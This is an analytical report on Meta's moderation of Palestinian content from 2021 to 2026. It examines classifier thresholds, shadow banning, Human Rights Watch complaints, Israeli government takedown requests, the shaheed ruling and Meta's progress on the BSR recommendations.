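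An invented example shows what such a change can do. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 60 of every 100 comments scored at 60 percent break the rules. Suppose also that users write 1,000 comments with scores above 80 percent, averaging 90 percent, 2,000 with scores between 40 and 80 percent, averaging 60 percent, and 3,000 with scores between 25 and 40 percent, averaging 32 percent.

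| Threshold (invented example) | Comments hidden | Violations hidden | Innocent comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 40 percent | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 25 percent | 6,000 | 3,060 | 2,940 |

With the threshold at 80 percent, one in ten hidden comments is innocent, compared with almost half at 25 percent. The last reduction has the worst trade-off, catching 960 more violations but hiding 2,040 more innocent comments, more than two for each additional violation.

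Meta defended the lower threshold. The 40 percent threshold had worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the territories broke the rules, and that Meta had lowered the threshold there to bring the results into line with other places. Meta's aim of equalising how much abuse readers saw was defensible, particularly in a week when people were taunting the families of the dead and kidnapped.

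But Meta could only equalise results for readers by treating writers differently. If a man in Ramallah and a man in Haifa each wrote a comment that scored 30 percent, Meta hid the first and left the second up. If the scores were accurate, the first comment was no more likely to break the rules than the second. Meta hid it because of what other people in the Palestinian territories were posting. *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published by the BBC in December 2024, quoted leaked messages in which a Meta engineer worried that the order could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and justified it by a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. It said it had since reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

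These figures depend on accurate scores, but the Journal had reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect. If the classifier wrongly scored ordinary Palestinian expressions as threats, and only 15 percent of the comments in the lowest band really broke the rules, the number of innocent comments hidden at the 25 percent threshold would rise from 2,940 to 3,450. If it missed Palestinian insults, and half of that band broke the rules, the number would fall to 2,400. The lower threshold would then partly correct for scores that were too low.

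Meta published nothing that would show which of these was closer to the truth. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites an older internal document that put the error rate of Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic at 77 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. That figure was for a different classifier, but it is a good reason not to take an Arabic score at face value.

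If the Hebrew classifier was not running on Instagram comments, it is unclear which comments the 40 percent threshold in Israel applied to. It may have covered Arabic and English comments there, or Meta may have had another filter for Hebrew.

The Oversight Board found that Meta had separately lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers delete posts for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from both Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta told the Board that it was putting safety first. It had also stopped recording strikes when software deleted copies of videos that its staff had already judged to be violations, so that people would not lose their accounts as a result. By 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the old thresholds.

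The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital in Gaza City. Software deleted the video from Instagram and rejected the user's appeal. No person looked at it until the Board took up the case, and Meta then restored it behind a warning screen. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures, but it disagreed that safety justified erring towards removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes.

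The Board thought that the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But the software had rejected the appeal because it had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so it might have deleted the video under the old threshold too. Restoring the thresholds would not have been enough to prevent errors in which the classifier had high confidence.

Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, analysed 3,520 complaints gathered by 7amleh and found that Meta had acknowledged 14 incorrect removals before 7 October and 248 after it. Cristiano concludes that moderation had become less accurate, which is what lower thresholds should produce. Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, or 7amleh better at choosing which cases to pursue.

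### A mistranslation, a set of stickers and a flag

Shtaya cites three other incidents that autumn that persuaded many Palestinians that Meta's software was biased against them. In one, an Instagram user's profile described him as Palestinian and included a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". The app's automatic translation read: "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." Meta apologised and blamed a bug. Ynetnews explained that the translation system elaborated on whatever text it was given. A system that fills gaps with likely words will reproduce associations in its training text, and this one had evidently learned to connect Palestinians with terrorism. The translator did not decide which posts to remove, so the incident does not prove that Meta's classifiers had learned the same connection, but the suspicion is reasonable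 because they may have learned from similar text.

The Guardian reported on WhatsApp's sticker generator, as noted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *7amleh launches briefing on Palestinian digital rights situation since October 7th 2023*. Shtaya wrote that prompts such as "Muslim boy Palestinian" often produced pictures of guns or boys holding them, while "Israeli boy" produced children playing football and reading. Prompts for the Israeli army mostly produced smiling, unarmed people in uniform. The paired prompts are better evidence than a single embarrassing output, and the unarmed soldiers are hard to explain except by a skew in the model or its safeguards. But a handful of prompts cannot show how often this happened, and the generator was not used for moderation.

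The Intercept reported in October 2023 that Instagram had hidden a comment consisting of three Palestinian flag emojis. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed that the company hid comments containing the emoji in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. He cited the DOI policy and a ban on celebrating or mocking anyone's death, and said that Meta had no special standard for this flag. 7amleh's claim that Meta had begun to treat the flag itself as a harmful symbol goes further than what Stone confirmed.

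Stone's defence makes sense for a row of flags under a photograph of a murdered Israeli family, but it explains less well how software could judge a comment made up only of flags, which has no words to go on. Meta also has a guideline for reducing the distribution of comments that it predicts people will hide or report, based partly on how often users have reported similar ones. Under such a rule, people who dislike the flag could get comments containing it shown less by reporting them often enough, without anyone at Meta deciding that the flag was offensive. Whether this happened in October 2023 is unknown.

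### Shadow banning

Shtaya's evidence of shadow banning includes her own Instagram account. She told Front Line Defenders that people had to type her full name before the account would appear in search. A selfie in her stories might get a few thousand views, she said, but a video about digital rights would get about a hundred, even though her work was widely shared, including by pages with more than a million followers. Meta used to tell campaigners that its ranking favoured original material over re-shared posts, but her videos were original. She expected the company to say instead that people prefer personal pictures, and she replied that nobody knows what a story contains before opening it.

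That reply is only partly convincing. If the first viewers leave an explanatory video after two seconds, a ranking system may show it to fewer people without any penalty on the account. The search problem is harder to explain without a penalty, because hiding accounts in search was a known one. Shtaya believes Meta limits her reach because she criticises it on its own platforms. She reported the problem, got no proper answer, and has no direct evidence of the motive.

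The causes that BSR had suggested for lost reach in May 2021 (strikes, software faults and emergency measures) were all possible again in October 2023. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily changing Facebook comment settings amid Israel-Hamas war* reported another fault in Instagram stories, which Meta said "affected accounts equally around the globe" and had nothing to do with the stories' subject. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content* reported Meta's announcement that it would lower the threshold at which its software stopped recommending possible violations. Shtaya added in the interview that, since early 2024, users had needed to change a setting to see political content. Any of these could sharply reduce a Palestinian's audience without anyone singling that person out.

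Outsiders cannot tell them apart because they cannot see how many people a post would normally have reached. Even Meta's direct answers may not help. Cristiano found that in 273 of 7amleh's appeals, the company replied that an account was "active and unrestricted", though users often continued to report restrictions.

Journalists have nevertheless tested parts of the claim. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters operated nearly 100 accounts by hand because Meta limits automated testing. They found that Instagram heavily demoted non-graphic images of war, suppressed hashtags, and hid comments without telling the people who wrote them. Demoting images because they show war would hurt people in Gaza more than almost anyone, whatever their opinions.

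The BBC compared Facebook engagement (comments, reactions and shares) in the year before 7 October 2023 with the year after. Engagement fell by 77 percent for 20 Palestinian news organisations and rose by nearly 37 percent for 20 Israeli ones. It rose by nearly 100 percent for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, which rules out a general penalty on Arabic or on Arabic news about the war. Engagement does not measure how many people saw a post, but Palestine TV's own statistics showed a 60 percent drop in that number.

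Meta replied that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and that any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed a particular voice was "unequivocally false". The focus on the war may explain much of the gap between Palestinian outlets and the others. Palestinian outlets would also have collected more DOI penalties and posted more of the kind of footage that Meta put behind warning screens and stopped recommending. Some of their readers in Gaza had no electricity or internet. The figures are strong evidence that Palestinian news lost much of its audience on Facebook, but they do not show that Meta kept a list of people to suppress.

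Shtaya told Front Line Defenders that she expected Meta to concede the point eventually, as it had over the word *shaheed*. A company's past denials are a reason to distrust the next one, but they are not evidence about her account.

### The cases Human Rights Watch collected

The largest collection of complaints from the war's first weeks is Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises*, published in December 2023. The organisation asked for evidence of censorship on Instagram, X and TikTok, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, and invited people of every viewpoint to respond. It reviewed 1,285 reports received by 28 November, along with some public cases, and excluded those with too little evidence and those it could not confirm were peaceful. That left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, of which 1,049 involved support for Palestine and one support for Israel.

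The ratio is very weak evidence of how Meta treated the two sides, because the respondents selected themselves, and the researchers warned that the cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution. The study did not cover harmful posts that stayed online, though users sent in examples, such as a comment saying "Make Gaza a parking lot" that Instagram had declined to remove.

Most of the cases were in English, so poor handling of Palestinian Arabic cannot explain them. Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which it used in hundreds of cases to remove comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". One user said that the removals took hours at first and were almost instant the next day. A plausible explanation is that anti-spam software reacts when thousands of people post the same few words, as both spammers and protesters do. Meta also removed a picture of a dead father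 holding his dead daughter, posted by several users, under its rule against nudity, although both were fully clothed. An image classifier could make that mistake far more easily than a person could.

Human Rights Watch inferred the role of automation from patterns like these, since Meta publishes no error rates for its automated tools. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal button was missing or did nothing. Meta replied that its human rights responsibilities guided its crisis measures. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the company still allowed a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech.

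Some removals began with a government request. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to take down posts under the platforms' own rules, without a court order. Shtaya said in the interview that the unit sent "hundreds of thousands" of posts and that platforms accepted 94 percent of its requests. The percentage matches the figure an Israeli official gave the press in November 2023, but it covers all platforms. Her number of posts looks far too high, since the official count was 9,500 requests in the war's first five weeks, nearly 60 percent of them to Meta, and 5,990 in all of 2021.

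### Writing around the filter

People who expect their posts to be removed change what they write. Users told Human Rights Watch that they had become less willing to comment or argue about the war, and one did not appeal a removal for fear of attracting Meta's attention. Shtaya had written in CJR in February 2023 that journalists had to think carefully about how to frame news to keep it online. She cited a 7amleh finding that two-thirds of young Palestinians avoided political participation on social media because of censorship. The finding does not separate fear of the platforms from anything else respondents understood by censorship. Israel and the Palestinian authorities have both arrested people for their posts, so Meta is unlikely to be the only reason respondents held back.

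Others keep posting but disguise the words. Israel Hayom (2021) described a Palestinian whose Facebook page had been taken down 17 times. He had learned to avoid the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner", and to put symbols or spaces between the letters when he named militant groups. Some users in the region wrote in an old form of Arabic script without the dots that distinguish many of its letters. Internal Facebook documents showed that this had got past Instagram's hate speech filters. The method works just as well for actual hate speech, so the company has a good reason to train its classifiers to handle undotted text.

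Shtaya understands why people disguise words to get past moderation, but she is sceptical of it. She told Front Line Defenders that any disguise is a short-term solution, because the algorithms will learn it. She also objects that someone who searches for "Palestine" to learn what is happening will not find posts in which the writer has broken up the word with dots or replaced it with a watermelon, and may find only old material. The people documenting the war would then have hidden their evidence from strangers, who most need to find it. She is more tolerant of "breaking the algorithm" by posting a selfie between several political posts, because that leaves the words intact.

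Nobody has measured how many readers a post loses when its writer disguises the spelling of a word. A good search engine could learn to match "P.a.l.e.s.t.i.n.e" with the ordinary word, but a moderation classifier could use the same software. A disguise that still gets past moderation will therefore usually also hide the post from people searching for the word.

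## Her demands and what Meta had done by 2026

Shtaya regards disguised spelling as a stopgap and wants Meta to change its policies. She made most of her demands in the October 2024 interview with Front Line Defenders, before two of the changes described below. Coalitions of rights groups made others in the joint statement that Human Rights Watch published in September 2022 and in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a letter to Nick Clegg. 7amleh signed both, and Shtaya's employer, Digital Action, signed the letter.

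### What she and the coalitions ask for

Shtaya wants Meta to hire more moderators who understand local politics and language, and to publish how many it has. She pointed to the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which requires such figures for Europe. She said campaigners in the Middle East had "never got this information" because nobody there could hold the company legally accountable. She also gave a commercial reason for the neglect, saying that Israel's advertising purchasing power equals that of Egypt, Jordan and Palestine combined.

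The European law is a narrower precedent than she suggested. It requires the largest platforms to report on their moderators, and on the accuracy of their automated moderation, for each official EU language. That excludes Arabic and Hebrew, and the law does not require figures by dialect. But if Meta can report on Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, it could presumably do the same for Arabic.

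She also wants Meta to prepare for crises instead of only "firefighting" once they start. Meta's trusted partner programme gives selected civil society groups a special channel for reporting urgent cases. Shtaya called this "neither efficient nor appropriate", because it leaves outsiders to find posts that have already done harm. She said Meta had assured campaigners before October 2023 that it was ready for another crisis like the one in May 2021.

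This demand partly conflicts with her complaint about over-enforcement. If Meta uses classifiers to search for incitement, it will also remove more innocent posts, as it has in Arabic. She would rather have people do more of the moderation, but they cannot review every post.

Shtaya thinks political leaders should face stricter moderation than other users, rather than exemptions, because they shape policy and influence their followers. But removing their posts would also remove a public record of what they said, and she objects to Meta's deletion of Palestinian documentation of the war for the same reason.

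In November 2023, Shtaya called for an independent external audit of the changes Meta had made since the BSR report, and of their effect on hate speech and incitement. The Hebrew classifier, which Meta had marked "Complete", supported her case for an audit.

The 2024 coalition made the most explicit demands for reasons and a usable appeal. Its 12 groups asked Meta to tell users why it had removed a post, including whether a government had requested the removal, and to offer human review. They also asked for the Hebrew classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that actually break the rules) and recall (the share of violations it catches). Recall would test Shtaya's claim that Meta leaves Hebrew incitement online. Testing her claim about over-removal would require the precision of the Arabic classifiers, which the groups did not specifically request.

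| Demand | Made by | Nearest BSR recommendation | Meta's final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose government requests | Coalitions; Shtaya criticises the secrecy | 14: publish the number of requests that cite Meta's own rules | In progress |
| Publish moderator numbers by language and dialect | Shtaya | 8: determine the staffing needed for Hebrew and Arabic | Complete, without published numbers |
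| Specific reasons and a usable appeal | 2024 coalition | 5: explain how a post broke the rules | No further action |
| Equal competence in Arabic and Hebrew | Shtaya and coalitions | 9, 10 and 11: dialect routing, a dialect classifier, Hebrew classifiers | Complete |
| Prevention before a crisis | Shtaya | 17: track over- and under-enforcement during a crisis | Implemented before September 2022 |
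| Less reliance on trusted partners | Shtaya | 18: expand the channels they use | Complete |
| Independent audit of the changes | Shtaya, later 7amleh | None; 15, on checking accuracy in Arabic, is closest | Implemented before September 2022 |

Some of these matches are only approximate. For instance, BSR wanted Meta to give trusted partners a better channel, while Shtaya wants Meta to need them less.

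### Sixteen of 21

Meta (2025) published its final update on the BSR report in December 2025, covering work up to June. It counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, and said it would take no further action on four. In the previous update, Meta had counted ten as complete. It had since finished two more, dialect routing and the changes to the trusted partner channel. The other four additions were measures that it said were already in place by September 2022. Meta had previously listed them under "no further updates" and now moved them to the implemented column "for ease of understanding".

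Moving them was reasonable, but it makes progress since 2024 look faster than it was. Two of the four recommendations called for controls on adding words to blocklists, which address the #AlAqsa mistake, and Meta said in 2023 that it knew of no comparable error since. The other two concerned accuracy checks and crisis monitoring, and Meta answered that it already did what BSR recommended.

"Fully implemented" also overstates Meta's progress, because the count includes partial implementation. BSR had advised Meta to consider dropping the DOI policy's ban on praise. Meta marked this advice complete in 2023, when it had finished reviewing the policy but had not yet changed it. In January 2024 it announced that it had replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification". It also allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights, and stopped recording strikes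 for unclear references to listed events and ideologies. In February 2023 it had already raised the number of strikes that made a Facebook profile read-only from two to seven. These changes should reduce the harm from a single mistaken strike.

The dialect classifier is the clearest example of an item Meta marked "complete" without building the tool in question. BSR had asked Meta only to assess whether such a classifier was feasible and desirable. Meta did so and decided instead to add software that identifies a post's dialect. That software can tell Palestinian Arabic from Moroccan, but it does not judge whether a post breaks a rule.

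In November 2024, Meta launched a dialect routing system, which detects the dialect of a post and sends it to the moderators most likely to understand it. This should prevent some mistakes by moderators, but it does not help when a classifier deletes a post before any person sees it. Better decisions by moderators might eventually improve the classifier's training data. Meta wrote that it expected fewer errors, but it gave no error rate from before or after the launch.

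Meta says its changes to the trusted partner channel have already made responses faster. Figures in Cristiano's study offer some support, since the share of 7amleh's appeals that got no reply fell from 58.8 percent before 7 October 2023 to 31.8 percent afterwards. But the war began before Meta reviewed the channel at the end of 2023, so the changes may not explain the improvement.

Meta dropped two recommendations in the final update, including one to give users fuller reasons for strikes. Meta said that it already gave specific reasons in the vast majority of cases and that other work had higher priority. Cristiano could identify the rule at issue in only 32.5 percent of 7amleh's cases, and sometimes had to infer it from the post. Those cases are not typical of Meta's decisions, and users may have left notices out of their submissions, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on Meta's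 statement as it applies to Palestinian users.

The other was to measure how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Meta cited limited resources for not doing so. BSR had lacked this kind of data, and Meta's decision means that outsiders will continue to lack it. Jewish groups that say Meta misses antisemitism lose as much from this decision as Palestinians do.

### Requests from the Israeli government

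Meta has also not yet published the number of posts it removes after governments report them for breaking Meta's rules. In 2022 it committed to publishing this number. Three years later it was still building the systems to record such requests, which arrive in many formats, and it gave no date for publication.

When Israel's Cyber Unit reports a post under Meta's own rules and Meta agrees that it breaks them, Meta normally removes it everywhere and leaves the removal out of its public reports on legal restrictions. If a government instead tells Meta that a post is illegal, Meta can block it in that country and include it in those reports.

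Shtaya said platforms had accepted 87 to 90 percent of the unit's requests before the 94 percent reported in November 2023. She attributed that range to the Israeli government and thought it dated from 2019. The 2022 coalition put Meta's historical rate at around 90 percent. Outsiders cannot check these numbers without Meta's count.

A high acceptance rate could mean that Meta defers to Israeli officials, or that the officials mostly report clear violations. To find out which, an auditor would have to compare how Meta handles the officials' reports with how it handles ordinary users' reports of similar posts.

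*Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes company records of more recent requests. During the war with Iran, Israel asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Ayatollah Khamenei, supported Iranian attacks or showed where missiles had landed. In some cases the State Attorney's office claimed only that the posts broke Meta's rules, not that they broke Israeli law. Meta complied with some of the requests, though the records don't make clear on what grounds, and it would not say how many it had granted. The documents concern Iran rather than Palestinian posts, but they confirm that Israel was still using the method Shtaya describes.

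Meta's spokesperson replied that anyone can report content and that the company assesses it under its policies regardless of who flagged it. If true, this answers a charge of favouritism in individual decisions, but not the charge that the system as a whole is uneven. Suppose 100 Arabic posts and 100 Hebrew posts break the rules, and officials report 80 of the Arabic posts and none of the Hebrew ones. Meta could judge every report correctly and still leave far more violations online in Hebrew. The rules can add to the imbalance. Biddle notes that Meta restricts praise of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are on its list, but not of the American or Israeli military.

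### The argument over *shaheed*

Shtaya counts the long dispute over the word *shaheed* as a success. She said campaigners told Meta for years that it was censoring posts containing the word, and Meta always denied it. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, Meta reviewed its treatment of the word in 2020 but could not decide what to do. In 2023 it asked the Board for advice and admitted that its approach might have caused wrongful removals on a large scale. Shtaya was happy to read in Meta's request that the word led to more removals than any other on its platforms.

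Meta's rule treated *shaheed* as a violation whenever it referred to someone on the DOI list. Applied correctly, the rule would not have affected posts about other people. Yet Cristiano describes a post removed under the DOI policy in which a user mourned a mother killed in an Israeli strike and recalled being sent to "the martyrs' tent" to say goodbye to her. Meta also acted against a farewell to Sameh Aqtash, a man with no ties to any listed group who was shot dead near Hawara in February 2023.

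The Board recommended in March 2024 that Meta end the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove posts that used the word for a listed person only if they also showed weapons, expressed an intention to use or carry weapons or advocated doing so, or referred to an attack on Meta's list of violent events. Posts that broke another rule, for example by glorifying a listed person, would still be removed. Meta accepted the main recommendations in July 2024 and later committed to implementing them in full.

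Cristiano found 17 cases involving the word in 7amleh's records, but none from July 2024 to the end of 2025 in which Meta acted because of it. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven such cases in that period, so the new rule probably made a difference. But the records include a Ramallah News post about the funeral of a "martyr" killed in Nablus in April 2025, which Meta removed and then restored on appeal. Another part of the post may have triggered the removal, but the case suggests that the DOI policy could still lead Meta to remove expressions of mourning.

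A week after relaxing this rule, Meta began removing attacks on "Zionists" when the word stood for Jews or Israelis and came with dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm or denials of existence. 7amleh wants Meta to reverse this change because Zionism is a political ideology. The rule as written still allows criticism of the ideology, but that distinction is harder to apply in practice. In November 2025 an Israeli activist lost an account after reposting material that included a video of the historian Ilan Pappé criticising Zionism.

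### Less searching for hate, but not for terrorism

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus automated enforcement on illegal and "high-severity" violations, including terrorism, and rely more on user reports for the rest. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Meta said the changes were meant to reduce mistakes and excessive censorship. It later denied that they had led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

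The exception for terrorism matters a great deal to Palestinians because so many of the removals they dispute fall under the DOI policy. Such removals continued. In April 2025, Meta took down a journalist's post that quoted a clearly attributed Hamas statement about ceasefire negotiations, and later restored it. On hate speech, Meta moved away from the proactive approach that Shtaya had demanded for Hebrew content, and even an accurate Hebrew classifier does little good if Meta waits for someone to report a post.

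Palestinians may also have benefited, since fewer automated searches for hate speech should mean fewer political posts are mistaken for it. Cristiano argues that the policy gives other people more freedom while Palestinians remain under exceptional restrictions. That is plausible given what Meta kept, but the study does not compare complaints from before and after January 2025, so it cannot show how large either effect was.

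### Five years of complaints

In June 2026, Cristiano, of Utrecht University, and 7amleh published the largest analysis of 7amleh's records. It covers 3,520 complaints from January 2021 to December 2025, divided almost equally between Facebook and Instagram. The researchers recorded the penalty, the policy involved and Meta's replies, and judged whether the decision was fair where they had enough information.

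Only 620 submissions, 17.6 percent, included a screenshot of both the penalty and the content that led to it. Another 1,809 showed only the penalty, and the rest had no screenshot. The submissions often didn't show earlier violations that might explain a suspension.

Suspension was the most common penalty, in 33.7 percent of cases, ahead of account restrictions and removals of single posts. Meta restored content or accounts in about 926 cases after 7amleh intervened, usually without a clear explanation. These restorations are the study's best evidence that Meta made many mistakes. But, as Cristiano acknowledges, the complainants selected themselves and the study doesn't compare them with other users.

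Some of the changes over time are smaller than they appear. Among cases in which Meta communicated with 7amleh, the researchers rated 20.6 percent of decisions unfair before October 2023 and 51.5 percent afterwards, but they could not assess nearly three-quarters of the earlier cases. Among those they could assess, the share rated unfair rose from 78 to 90 percent. The reported rise in restorations, from 17 before the war to 330 after it began, covers only cases with a clear reply from Meta. The study's totals imply that well over 200 other restorations came before the war.

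Cristiano calls the pattern "platformicide", which he defines as the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians' presence online. The data suggest a recurring problem, but complaints and Meta's brief replies cannot establish intent. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) described the study's conclusion more cautiously, saying that the study did not find deliberate censorship of individual users. It presented Meta's side only by citing earlier statements that the company was working on accuracy in Arabic, dialect routing and clearer explanations. Novara Media asked Meta for comment but printed no reply.

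7amleh used the findings to renew the call for an independent public audit, this time covering the period since October 2023. It also worked with shareholders on a proposal at Meta's 2026 annual meeting to have the company report on how well its human rights reviews prevent moderation failures, with a focus on Gaza. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted for it, according to 7amleh's *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026). A report by Meta about itself would still fall short of the external audit Shtaya requested.

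Turkey has begun to apply the kind of legal pressure Shtaya considers necessary. In August 2026 the country's human rights and equality institution ruled that Meta had discriminated based on political and philosophical opinion by removing pro-Palestinian Instagram posts and restricting an account's livestreams. Haberler's *TİHEK'ten Meta'ya Filistin kararı* (2026) put the fine on Meta's Istanbul subsidiary at 256,357 lira, a few thousand US dollars.
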